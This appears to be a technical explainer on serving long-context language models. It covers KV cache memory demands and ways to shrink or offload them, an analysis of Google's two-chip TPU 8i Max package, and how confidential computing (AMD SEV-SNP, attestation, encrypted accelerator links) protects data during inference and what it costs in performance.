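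Coding agents often open files as they work, in whatever order the task requires. Two agents that read the same file at different points in their work cannot share its cache under this rule. An agent that edits a file near the start of its context also loses the cache for everything after the edit. *A Policy-Driven Runtime Layer for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) therefore treats the instructions, tool descriptions and worked examples at the start of a prompt as shareable between sessions, and each session's later history as private.

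Sharing also requires the same model and access to the stored cache. When consecutive Deep Research calls stayed on one deployment (one running copy of the model service), they reused 88.9% of their context on average. When the next call went to another deployment of the same model in the same region, reuse was 29.0%. Arya and colleagues caution that this is an association, but it could be explained by the second deployment not having the cache.

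When agents' prefixes match, the chip stores the shared prefix only once, which saves memory capacity. This saves less bandwidth, because the chip still reads the prefix separately for each agent unless the software groups their attention calculations.

### The memory wall

Processor speed has grown faster than the rate at which memory can supply data, and engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit computing speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The gap is wider for AI because computing speed on shorter numbers has grown even faster. *Combating the Memory Walls* identifies memory capacity as a second wall for agents with long contexts.

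Adding more HBM is expensive. Ma and Patterson find that its price per gigabyte rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025, while the price of ordinary server memory fell by nearly half from 2022 to 2025. All memory became more expensive in 2026. HBM also requires advanced packaging, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that shortages of packaging capacity have repeatedly limited AI chip production.

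SRAM is far too small for most long contexts, although Google Cloud promotes TPU 8i's larger SRAM as a place for the KV cache. Its 384 megabytes would hold about 2,300 tokens of the example model's cache, even if it stored nothing else. Splitting the model across 64 chips would raise that to 150,000 tokens, but for only one user. Keeping the cache in SRAM is more plausible for models with very compact caches, which developers have recently begun to build.

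### How far can software reduce the need?

Model developers have shrunk the cache by storing its numbers in fewer bits, using fewer attention layers, or both. The table shows the effect of these methods on the example model's cache at a million tokens. The last row shows a different model, designed from the start for a small cache.

| Design | Cache for one million tokens |
|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 328 GB |
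| 8-bit numbers | 164 GB |
| 4-bit numbers with shared scales | 92 GB |
| 8-bit numbers, full attention in a quarter of the layers | 41 GB |
| 4-bit numbers with shared scales, full attention in a quarter of the layers | 23 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.9 GB |

Storing the numbers in the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size with almost no loss of quality, according to *UltraQuant* (2026). Going to 4 bits is harder. Du, Ng and colleagues found in *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) that a standard 4-bit method lowered a small Qwen3 model's average benchmark score by 8.5 points. One cause was that attention in a long context is spread across so many tokens that most get a tiny share. In long reasoning tasks, the method rounded nearly 90% of the blocks of shares to zero, so the model ignored those tokens.

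Du and colleagues corrected this by scaling the small shares up before rounding. They also stored each query as the sum of two 4-bit numbers, because rounding the query had caused more error than rounding the keys. With these and other changes, scores stayed within 0.5 points of the 16-bit version, and peak throughput on Nvidia's B300 chips was 2.4 to 3 times as high. This is good evidence that carefully designed 4-bit caches work, although the Nvidia software would need adapting for TPUs.

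Short numbers also help with idle sessions. In the replay of Microsoft's busiest hour, Arya and colleagues kept 4-bit copies of caches that the system would otherwise have deleted. Then 13.6% of calls had to recompute their context, less than half as many as with perfect foresight. The replay did not test whether the 4-bit copies made answers worse.

**Sparse attention.** A model with sparse attention reads only the earlier tokens that seem most relevant to the next one. This can greatly reduce the memory bandwidth it needs. Sparse attention alone does not reduce the capacity it needs, as *Lachesis* points out, because a token that is irrelevant now may matter later and has to stay in memory. Deleting old tokens does save capacity, but it makes the model less accurate in long tasks.

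**Linear and hybrid attention.** Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. The summary loses detail, and *KVBuffer* (2026) reports that basic versions of linear attention are worse at finding facts in long contexts. Many developers therefore build hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers. Qwen3.5-27B uses full attention in 16 of its 64 layers, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026).

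Other hybrids use a sliding window, which limits most layers to the most recent tokens. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model in which 27 of 32 layers have a window of just 128 tokens. At a context of 256,000 tokens, this reduces the cache from 32 to 5 gibibytes.

A hybrid's cache still grows in the layers that keep full attention. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) reports that in Qwen3.5 models, the cache becomes larger than the fixed-size summaries at only 768 tokens. The chip also needs bandwidth to read and update the summaries for every request at every step. *SketchSSM* (2026) found that linear attention took 42% to 75% of decode time in three recent hybrids running the largest batches that fit in memory. Because smaller caches allow larger batches, hybrids shift part of the problem from memory capacity to bandwidth.

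Converting an existing model can take a lot of computing time. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding* cites Jet-Nemotron, a two-billion-parameter hybrid that was 12 times as fast as its base model at 64,000 tokens but took 18,328 H100 GPU-hours to train.

Some models are designed to compress their own cache, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has taken this furthest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger V4 model needs 10% as much cache at a million tokens as its predecessor, V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that needs 890 bytes of cache per token, where DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much. The new model merges neighbouring tokens into single cache entries, shares those entries between several layers and stores them as 4-bit numbers. The 890 bytes exclude a small, fixed-size cache for the most recent tokens.

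This is about 184 times less than the example model uses at 8 bits. If Microsoft's Deep Research sessions had used caches this compact, the upper limit would have been about 1.4 terabytes instead of 501.8, and five TPU 8i chips could have held it.

*Lachesis* rejects compression as a lasting solution because it shrinks the cache only by a constant factor while contexts keep growing. This objection is fair for a factor of two or four but much weaker for a factor of 184. However, developers have to train the model for this kind of attention, so operators cannot simply add it to a finished model. DeepSeek reports better results than with its previous Flash model, but it also changed the model's size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the smaller cache.

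The amount of HBM Google needs for long contexts depends heavily on Gemini's design, and Google has not published the size of Gemini's cache. Smaller caches may lead customers to run more agents rather than buy fewer chips.

An operator can move an idle agent's cache to cheaper memory or storage, such as the host's ordinary memory, solid-state drives or shared storage, and bring it back when the agent resumes. Over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, moving the example's 164 gigabytes would take just over three seconds. Recomputing that cache would take nearly five minutes on one TPU 8i, even at its peak speed for 8-bit numbers. Moving the cache is therefore better for long contexts, though many agents resuming at once would compete for the link.

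This method frees HBM only between calls. With full attention, the model reads the whole cache for every new token, so an active agent's cache has to be in fast memory. The cheaper tiers can also fill up. Google Cloud says caches often outgrow a server's own memory and drives, and suggests an external file system as the next step. SemiAnalysis' *KV cache DRAM P2P pooling* describes another option, pooling many servers' ordinary memory so that any of them can reuse a cached prefix.

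Ma and Patterson propose new hardware for this purpose, called High Bandwidth Flash. A stack would hold about ten times as much data as a stack of HBM, with a similar read speed. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it would not suit a cache that changes with every token. It could hold text that changes slowly, such as a large code database.

Operators can also run prefill on machines with more computing power and decode on machines with more memory bandwidth. This keeps one user's long prompt from delaying another's answer and lets operators choose the batch size for each phase. However, it does not make the cache smaller, and the prefill machines have to send each finished cache over the network to the decode machines.

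Hybrid models make that transfer much easier. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that, at 32,000 tokens, a model with full attention produced about 60 gigabits of cache data a second, compared with 4.7 for a sliding-window hybrid.

TPU customers are only now getting the tools for these last two methods. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) still listed separate prefill and cache offloading as upcoming work for outside users. By November, Google had released TPU Sync as open-source software, according to InfoQ's *Google Open-Sources TPU Sync for KV Cache and Weight Transfer on TPUs* (2026). The software moves caches between HBM, host memory, shared storage and the data centre network.

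## What does TPU 8i Max gain from two chips on one package?

TPU 8i Max should read a long context about twice as fast as one TPU 8i, because each of its two chips reads half. Two separate TPU 8i chips working together could do the same, so the shared package is an advantage only if it gives the chips a faster link, shortens their routes through the network, or saves space and power in the rack. Google has published nothing about the link or the network, and it gives no numbers for its claims about racks.

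### Configuration

Google Cloud describes TPU 8i Max only as a multiple of TPU 8i, so the compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth values below come from Tom's Hardware, which doubled the April figures. The last two rows show what the package would have if both chips kept all their memory and links.

| | TPU 8i | TPU 8i Max | Basis for the Max figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak compute (FP4) | 10.1 PFLOPS | About 20.2 PFLOPS | Derived: Google states double |
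| SRAM | 384 MB | 768 MB | Derived: Google states double |
| HBM bandwidth | 8.6 TB/s | About 17.2 TB/s | Derived: Google states double |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 576 GB | Assumption: Google gives no figure |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 19.2 Tb/s | 38.4 Tb/s | Assumption: Google gives no figure |

Doubled bandwidth does not guarantee doubled capacity, because capacity depends on how many layers of memory each stack has as well as the number of stacks. Bandwidth depends on the number of stacks and the speed of each. TPU 8i has eight stacks of 36 gigabytes, and heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* identifies the memory as HBM3e. HBM3e also comes in shorter stacks of 24 gigabytes. Sixteen of those could provide the full 17.2 terabytes a second but would hold only 384 gigabytes.

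The difference would affect how many users' caches fit on a package. In the earlier example, the model's weights take up 70 gigabytes and each user's million-token cache takes up 164. Alongside the weights, a package with 576 gigabytes could hold three caches, while one with 384 gigabytes could hold only one, the same as a single TPU 8i. The larger figure is more likely, because Google says it reused the existing chips, and shorter stacks would mean changing their memory. But memory was scarce and expensive in 2026, so Google had a reason to use less of it.

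Tom's Hardware suggests that doubling the bandwidth this way may let Google avoid moving to HBM4, the next generation of the memory. That holds for the package as a whole, but each chip still has the same HBM3e bandwidth as before, and Google has to pay for twice as many chips and memory stacks to get the higher total.

### How fast could it answer?

With full attention, the example model reads its whole 164-gigabyte cache for each new token. At 8.6 terabytes a second, one TPU 8i would take about 19 milliseconds. On TPU 8i Max, each chip could store the keys and values for four of the model's eight key-value heads. The two chips would read their halves at the same time, in about 9.5 milliseconds. Reading the cache therefore limits a single request to about 52 tokens a second on TPU 8i and 105 on TPU 8i Max.

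Real speeds would be lower because the chips must read the 70 gigabytes of weights as well as the cache, which reduces the limits to about 37 and 74 tokens a second. Memory also rarely delivers its full rated bandwidth. At 80% of it, the speeds would fall to about 29 and 59 tokens a second, before counting the time the chips spend exchanging results.

In speculative decoding, a common technique, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model reads its cache once per pass, so it can produce more than one token per read if the draft is good. This speeds up both TPU 8i Max and a single TPU 8i, so TPU 8i Max would still be about twice as fast.

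The cache matters much less for models that compress it heavily. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs about 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens, which one TPU 8i could read in a tenth of a millisecond. If it stored nothing else, the SRAM on TPU 8i Max could hold about 860,000 tokens of this cache, compared with about 4,700 tokens of the example model's.

### What would customers use it for?

Google's suggested uses for TPU 8i Max include work on large codebases, hours of video, mathematics and drug discovery. Dotson reports that Google developed the TPU while working on very large context windows for Gemini, which supports one million tokens.

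A million tokens is about four megabytes of text, or 100,000 lines of code at 40 characters a line. That is enough for many programs but only a small part of the largest ones. Several agents often work on the same code, so memory capacity is important. The ten coding agents in the earlier example needed about 410 gigabytes of cache if they could not share it, or about 480 gigabytes including the model's weights. They would fit on one TPU 8i Max package, which has 576 gigabytes, but would need two TPU 8i chips.

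Video fills a context faster. Google has used about 300 tokens per second of video for Gemini, so a million tokens covers just under an hour. Fitting several hours would require a larger window, fewer frames or a coarser encoding of each frame.

When a model works on mathematics, much of its context may be its own reasoning, so writing speed matters as well as capacity. If the example model already has a million tokens in its context, writing another 100,000 would take about 45 minutes on one TPU 8i and 23 on TPU 8i Max, counting only the time to read the weights and the original cache. Speed would also matter for a drug discovery agent reasoning over many papers and experimental results, although Google has not described such a system in detail.

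### Would two separate chips do just as well?

Two ordinary TPU 8i chips have the same combined compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth as TPU 8i Max. They can also split a model between them, as chips in a pod routinely do. The calculations above also apply to them, except for the time spent exchanging results.

TPU 8i Max doubles both the compute and the memory of TPU 8i, so the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth stays at about 1,170 operations per byte. Google Cloud says that scaling the two "in lockstep" keeps large workloads from stalling, but a model that leaves most of TPU 8i's arithmetic units waiting for data would leave the same share waiting on TPU 8i Max.

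Pooling the memory of two chips saves space and bandwidth. If two TPU 8i chips each keep a copy of the example model, each has room for one user with a million-token context. Sharing one copy frees 70 gigabytes and makes room for a third user. It also lets the chips read the weights once per step instead of twice, which would raise the speed for each of two users from about 37 to 43 tokens a second.

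Separate chips can also pool their memory, but they have to exchange results through the pod's network. Putting two chips on one package could make those exchanges faster.

### How do chips share a package?

Manufacturers put several pieces of silicon in one package partly because the machines that print chips can expose at most about 860 square millimetres at once, which limits the size of a single piece. Smaller pieces also waste less silicon, since a defect ruins only the piece it is on.

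TPU 8i already uses this approach. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, its two TensorCores are on core dies and its Collectives Acceleration Engine is on a separate chiplet. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a chiplet is a die designed to work with others in a package. TPU 8i Max therefore combines two chips, each made of several dies, and probably sixteen stacks of HBM.

There are three common ways to connect dies:

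- **Through the package's base.** The base, or substrate, is a small circuit board. It is cheap, but its wires are relatively coarse, so fewer fit between two dies.
- **Through a silicon interposer.** This is a thin sheet of silicon under the dies, with much finer wires. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC offers this in its CoWoS family of packaging methods.
- **Through silicon bridges.** These are small strips of silicon that the manufacturer embeds in the substrate only where two dies meet. Intel calls its version EMIB.

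Finer and shorter wires allow more connections and use less energy per bit. Nvidia, for example, says the link between the two large dies in its Blackwell chips carries 10 terabytes a second, or 5 each way if that figure counts both directions. Google's Ironwood also has two compute dies, and Google says the link between them is six times as fast as a link between chips.

A TPU 8i can send about 1.2 terabytes a second to all its neighbours combined. Each chip has four links leading off the board and two or three to other chips on the same board. If the links share the bandwidth evenly, the chip can send about 0.2 terabytes a second over each. A link between two chips on one package could be several times as fast, or 25 times as fast if it matched Blackwell's.

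Google has not said which method TPU 8i Max uses to connect its two chips, how much bandwidth the link has, or how long a message takes to cross it. It also has not said whether software treats the package as one large TPU or as two. A very fast link needs special circuits along the edge of each die. TPU 8i Max reuses existing chips, so unless Google built those circuits into TPU 8i from the start, the two chips may have to communicate through the same kind of links they would use on a board, with shorter wires but possibly no more bandwidth.

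Packaging also limits supply. James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, reports that TSMC's CoWoS lines are sold out through 2027 and considers EMIB the only credible alternative. The reported Intel order is for 2028, too late to help with a 2027 launch. An assembly fault also wastes more in a larger package, because it can ruin two chips and all their memory.

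### When would a faster link help?

The benefit of a faster link depends on whether the model is writing an answer or reading its input. If two chips split every layer of the example model, they have to combine their results twice per layer, or 160 times for each token the model writes. Each message contains only 8,192 numbers, about 16 kilobytes, which even a link of 0.2 terabytes a second can send in less than a tenth of a microsecond. When the model is writing, the fixed delay in starting and completing each exchange therefore matters more than bandwidth.

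Google has published no figure for that delay. Suppose an exchange takes two microseconds between separate chips and half a microsecond between two on the same package. All 160 exchanges would take 0.32 milliseconds on separate chips and 0.08 milliseconds on the package. With a million-token context, reading the cache and weights takes 13.6 milliseconds, so the package would be less than 2% faster.

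The gain would be larger for a model that reads little data per token. A mixture-of-experts model with a compact cache might read 11 gigabytes per token, which takes about 0.64 milliseconds on two chips. With the same number of exchanges, the package would make this model about a third faster. The link is therefore least useful for generating text with huge caches, which is Google's stated reason for the product. It would also help less if the model were spread over many packages, because most exchanges would still cross the network between them.

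The chips exchange much larger messages when reading the input. If the example model processes 8,192 tokens at a time, each exchange sends 134 megabytes in each direction. At 0.2 terabytes a second, 160 exchanges would take about 107 milliseconds, almost as long as the 114 milliseconds the two chips need for the matrix multiplications at their peak speed for 8-bit numbers. A link six times as fast would cut the exchange time to about 18 milliseconds, and one as fast as Blackwell's would cut it to about four.

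This is the strongest argument for putting the two chips on one package, but software can achieve some of the same gain with separate packages. It can send one set of results while the chips calculate the next, or give each chip half of the model's layers so that they exchange data only once per pass. Splitting the layers makes it harder to keep both chips busy with a single request.

A fair test would run the same model on one TPU 8i Max package and on two neighbouring TPU 8i chips, but nobody has published one. The third-party inference results that SemiAnalysis published in September 2026 were for Ironwood.

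### Could the package shorten the network?

If TPU 8i Max uses Boardfly with a package in place of each chip, which Google has not confirmed, a pod would have 2,048 active chips instead of 1,024. The longest route between packages would still be seven hops, plus a short crossing inside the package at either end. The longest route in Krause's design for joining several Boardfly pods is 15 hops. Very large models could therefore use twice as many chips on TPU 8i Max with only slightly longer routes between them.

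If the package had no more outside links than a single TPU 8i, each chip would have only half as much bandwidth to the rest of the pod. Google has not promised to double the links. For mixture-of-experts models, which send tokens all over the pod, the resulting congestion could cancel out the benefit of shorter routes.

### Twice the silicon in the same rack

Google Cloud says TPU 8i Max fits twice the silicon into the existing rack footprint, which gives data centres "significantly more computing power per square foot and per watt". The claim about floor space is plausible, because computing power per square foot doubles if a rack holds the same number of packages and each has twice the compute.

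The claim about power needs another explanation, because two chips normally use twice as much power as one. Chips are more efficient when they run more slowly, but Google promises twice the compute, so it has probably not slowed them much. The saving would have to come from shorter connections between the chips and from equipment they share, such as host CPUs and network hardware.

Suppose TPUs and their memory use 80 kilowatts in a 100-kilowatt rack, and everything else uses 20. Doubling only the TPUs and their memory would raise the total to 180 kilowatts, so the rack would have twice the compute for 1.8 times the power, or 11% more compute per watt. If the other equipment had to double as well, compute per watt would not improve.

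Density therefore helps most in data centres that are short of space. Many are short of electricity instead, and Vahdat called power "a binding constraint" when he introduced the April chips. A hall with 10 megawatts for its racks could run 100 of the original racks in the example but only 55 of the denser ones. Switching to the denser racks would free almost half the floor but add only about 10% more compute.

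Denser racks also need stronger cooling. The eighth-generation TPUs already depend on liquid cooling, which Vahdat says can handle densities that air cannot. To keep the cooling water from warming by more than 10°C, a 100-kilowatt rack needs about 140 litres a minute and a 180-kilowatt rack about 260. The data centre also needs cables, pumps and heat exchangers that can handle the extra power and heat, so an existing building may not be able to support a denser rack even if it takes up no more space.

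This could be a particular problem for companies that install TPUs on their own premises. LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026) describes both November systems as better suited to private data centres than to the cloud. Such companies may value a compact system, but they are less likely than Google to have much spare power and cooling.

### Which host CPU does it use?

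Tom's Hardware lists the host CPU of TPU 8i Max as "Not stated", while LeMagIT's summary says both November systems contain x86 cores. The x86 cores in TPU 8tx belong to its host, an AMD EPYC processor, not to the TPU itself.

There is no confirmation that TPU 8i Max also has an x86 host. AMD's announcement named only TPU 8tx, although AMD would have had good reason to publicize a second design win. LeMagIT may have attributed a feature of TPU 8tx to both systems. But an x86 host would not be unusual for a TPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, the April systems were the first to replace x86 hosts with Axion.

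Axion is the more likely host for TPU 8i Max, because Google already uses it with the same chips in TPU 8i. The number of hosts may matter more than their type. Vahdat reported in April that Google had doubled the number of host CPUs per server for TPU 8i. If a TPU 8i Max server has twice as many TPU chips but the same number of hosts, each host will have to supply data to twice as many chips, which would undo that improvement.

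## How can data stay protected while a model is using it?

TPU 8tx is designed for confidential computing, which protects data in use by decrypting it only inside hardware that the server's operator cannot read. AMD, Intel and Nvidia already sell processors that work this way. Researchers have found that the protection reduces a model's throughput by between almost nothing and about 40%, depending heavily on how the software moves data between the host CPU and the AI chip.

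### Storage, transit and use

When a hospital sends patient records to a cloud service, encryption in storage protects them from someone who steals a disk, and encryption in transit protects them from someone who intercepts them on the network. Neither protects the records while an ordinary server is processing them, because the server holds them decrypted in its memory.

Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and divides the server's memory among them. The cloud operator controls the hypervisor and can therefore examine a virtual machine's memory (*OpenPcc*, 2026).

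Ideally, a model would calculate on encrypted data without ever decrypting it. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can make calculations up to 10,000 times slower. At that rate, a model that normally writes 50 tokens a second would need more than three minutes for each token.

Ordinary encryption is much faster, but arithmetic on encrypted numbers gives meaningless results, so the processor has to work on the real values. When a company promises that data stays "encrypted in use", it means that the data is encrypted everywhere outside a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). In an AMD server, for example, the data is readable inside the processor but encrypted in the memory chips beside it.

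### How AMD isolates a virtual machine

AMD's current method is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), described in the white paper *AMD SEV-SNP* (AMD, 2020). AMD designed it assuming that the hypervisor, the server's startup software and all other virtual machines may be hostile and working together.

Every security check has to start with something the customer trusts without checking, called the **root of trust**. In SEV-SNP, this is the AMD Secure Processor, a small, separate processor that runs AMD's firmware on the same chip as the main processor cores. Each chip contains a unique secret, which the Secure Processor uses to prove that the chip is genuine.

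With memory encryption, the hardware generates a random key for each virtual machine and keeps it where no software can read it. The hardware uses the key to encrypt data on the way to memory and decrypt it on the way back, so a hypervisor that reads the memory gets only encrypted bytes. The hardware also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers, its smallest and fastest storage, whenever the virtual machine hands control back to the hypervisor.

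**Protection against tampering.** Encryption does not stop a hypervisor from changing data it cannot read. The hypervisor could copy a piece of encrypted memory and put it back later, which might restore the access rights of an employee who has left the hospital. SEV-SNP is designed so that a virtual machine either reads the value it last wrote or gets an error.

The processor keeps a table that records the owner of every 4-kilobyte page of memory, about 250 million pages in a server with a terabyte. Only a page's owner can write to it. A hypervisor could still try to swap one page for another, so the virtual machine confirms each page once before using it. A substituted page triggers an error because it is unconfirmed, and the virtual machine can then shut itself down.

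A remote customer also needs evidence that these protections are switched on. When the virtual machine starts, the Secure Processor calculates a digest of the machine's initial software. This digest is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the software changes. The virtual machine can later request an attestation report, which contains the digest, the security settings and data that the virtual machine supplies.

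The Secure Processor signs the report with a key it derives from the chip's secret and the firmware version. The signature shows that the report came from a genuine AMD chip and that the chip is not running old firmware disguised as a newer version. The customer can then decide whether to send any secrets.

AMD says it designed the hardware to do all this, but doesn't guarantee it. The design also doesn't cover some attacks, such as tampering with the memory's wiring while the machine is running.

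### Bringing an accelerator inside the boundary

SEV-SNP on its own protects data in the host CPU and its memory, but most of a large model's computation runs on a separate accelerator such as a GPU or TPU. SEV-SNP treats that accelerator as an untrusted device and blocks it from the virtual machine's private memory. The virtual machine instead copies data into a shared area called a bounce buffer, which both the accelerator and the hypervisor can read.

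This is good enough for a disk, because the virtual machine can encrypt the data first and the disk can store it without decrypting it. An accelerator needs the decrypted values to do its calculations, so the customer has to trust the accelerator too.

AMD (2023), in the white paper *AMD SEV-TIO*, extends the boundary with the help of two industry standards. Both apply to PCIe, the usual connection between a processor and the other devices in a server:

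- **TDISP** (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) specifies how a device proves its identity, locks its settings and keeps a virtual machine's data away from the host's software.
- **IDE** (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the traffic on the link and detects changes to it. Only the two ends hold the keys, so any switch between them handles encrypted data.

The Secure Processor first opens an encrypted control channel to a security module on the device and sets up the link's keys with it. The device then locks its configuration so that the hypervisor cannot alter it during the checks. The virtual machine checks the device's certificates, which identify the device and its manufacturer, and a report on its firmware and settings.

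If the virtual machine accepts the device, the Secure Processor records that decision in a table that the hypervisor cannot change. The hardware checks this table whenever the device tries to access memory. The device can then read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, without a bounce buffer. According to TechRadar, AMD describes TPU 8tx as following the same pattern of checking each accelerator before granting it direct access.

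The accelerator must also protect the data once it arrives. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes accelerators that decrypt data internally, keep the readable version in private memory and turn off debugging tools that could expose it. The HBM may therefore hold unencrypted data, which is safe only if the hardware blocks every outside attempt to read it.

A weaker approach gives a protected virtual machine exclusive use of an ordinary accelerator. The link between them carries unencrypted data, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight".

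Nvidia's current chips have their own confidential mode, which still uses bounce buffers. Software on the CPU encrypts the data before putting it in the buffer, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). The newer Blackwell chips also encrypt NVLink, the connection between GPUs.

Software for the TDISP approach is less mature. Patchew's *PCI/TSM* shows that Linux developers planned to add support in four phases and were working on the second in early 2026. Direct access to private memory and full device attestation were planned for the last two phases.

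### One request from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to summarize patient records with an AI developer's model, which runs on a cloud machine that neither of them owns. The hospital does not want the developer or the cloud operator to see its records, and the developer does not want the others to copy the model's weights. The steps below follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, using AMD's hardware.

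1. **The parties agree on the software.** A program on the virtual machine will load the model and answer requests. It contains no secrets, so everyone can inspect its source code. Each party builds the program independently and checks that the result is identical. They now know which digest to expect.
2. **The developer encrypts the weights.** It uploads them to ordinary cloud storage and keeps the key in its own key service.
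3. **The cloud operator starts the virtual machine.** The Secure Processor records the digest. The virtual machine creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to it, and a private key, which it needs to decrypt them. It then checks the accelerator and sets up the encrypted link.
4. **The developer checks the machine.** The key service examines the attestation reports for the virtual machine and the accelerator. It looks for valid signatures, current firmware, the right security settings and the expected digest. It also checks that the report contains a fingerprint of the virtual machine's public key, since an impostor could otherwise substitute its own. If everything matches, the service uses that public key to encrypt the weights' key and sends it over.
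5. **The hospital checks the machine.** It verifies the same evidence for itself, then encrypts the records with a fresh key that only the virtual machine can unlock.
6. **The model runs.** The virtual machine decrypts the records and sends them to the accelerator over the encrypted link. It encrypts the finished summary before returning it to the hospital.

The cloud operator stores and carries all the encrypted material but has none of the keys:

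| Key | Who or what holds it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Weights key | Developer's key service; virtual machine after the checks | Model weights in storage |
| Private key | Virtual machine | Keys that the developer and hospital send |
| Request key | Hospital and virtual machine | Records and summary on the network |
| Memory key | AMD processor | Virtual machine's memory |
| Link keys | AMD processor and accelerator | Data moving between them |

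A service can lose this protection by decrypting data outside the virtual machine, however secure that machine is. Many cloud services decrypt a customer's connection on a separate server before passing the request to the model, and the cloud operator could read the hospital's records on that server.

Security also depends on where the key service runs. Using the cloud operator's service is convenient, but someone who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the rules and release the weights. Running the service on the developer's own machines avoids this but is harder to build securely. The developer could also run it inside a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that guidelines from RAND, an American research institute, effectively require this for models whose theft would be especially dangerous.

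Attestation shows only that a program is the expected one, not that it is trustworthy. If the agreed program saved every record to an unprotected disk, its attestation report would still be valid. The hospital therefore has to inspect the code or rely on someone who has.

Both the hospital and the developer need to check the machine. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls this mutual attestation. They can delegate part of the checking. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, describes a commercial service that uses Intel's attestation service to check the hardware's evidence.

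The cloud operator can still learn a lot without reading the records. It can see when the hospital sends requests, roughly how long they are and how much computing they need. In AMD's 2020 design, the hypervisor can also read the memory in its encrypted form. AMD warns in its technical guidance that the same value in the same location always produces the same encrypted result. An operator that watches a location can therefore tell when its value changes and when an earlier value returns.

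Patterns of memory access may also reveal which software is running. The operator can always switch the machine off, because SEV-SNP does not guarantee that a virtual machine will keep running.

### How much does the protection slow a model down?

Published results vary widely, even for the same chip. Chrapek and colleagues tested Intel CPUs and Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used an H100 rented from Google Cloud. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) studied an H100 that had to keep switching between models. Asad and Grunseid tested Nvidia's newer B200.

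The table shows how much performance each system lost in confidential mode, as a share of its performance without it. Some of the studies divide by the slower, confidential performance instead, which makes the loss look larger, so their figures have been converted.

| Source | Hardware | Model | Batch size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel CPU | Llama 2 | 1 and 6 | 5–11% |
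| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B | Various | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B | 100 | 14% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50 | 17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Several, switched repeatedly | Not stated | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 | Under 1% |
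| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | About 3% |

The CPU result is for TDX, Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP. Part of that loss comes from running a virtual machine at all, which alone caused a 2–5% loss in the same tests. The loss rose to 12–24% when the model ran across two CPUs in one server, partly because the hardware had to encrypt everything that passed between them. Chrapek and colleagues did not test AMD's version but cite earlier work that found similar overheads.

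Wang and colleagues also report that when they sent Mistral-7B ten requests a second, the average wait for the first token rose from 280 to 341 seconds. But the server could finish only about 1.5 requests a second, so requests spent nearly all of that time in a queue. The 15% loss of throughput in that test is more informative, and it is close to the figure in the table. They suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity for similar systems. They had turned off Secure Boot, which checks a machine's startup software, so they don't claim that the system was fully secure.

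Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in showing that the protection causes little slowdown. Their method is sound, though, because they ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off, and they also published the unfavorable results. The comparison between standard and modified software is less reliable because the second model is nine times as large. A larger model takes longer to process each token, so a fixed delay slows it proportionally less.

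### Why moving data accounts for much of the cost

Once a model is running, its weights and KV cache stay in the accelerator's own memory, and calculations run at almost normal speed. Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to communication between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs.

The CPU controls the GPU through a stream of small commands, which confidential mode encrypts. In this mode, sending one command on the B200 took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. Qwen3.5-9B needed about 185 commands for each generation step, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. At a batch size of eight, throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second.

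The delay is the same no matter how many requests share a step. If a larger batch made the step last 20 milliseconds, the same commands would lengthen it by only 11%. This helps explain why Chrapek and colleagues found smaller losses with larger batches and longer inputs, and why *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same on Nvidia's H200.

Software can also bundle the commands. In a synthetic test with no serving software, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent every command separately. Recording the whole step as a single bundle reduced the increase to 4%.

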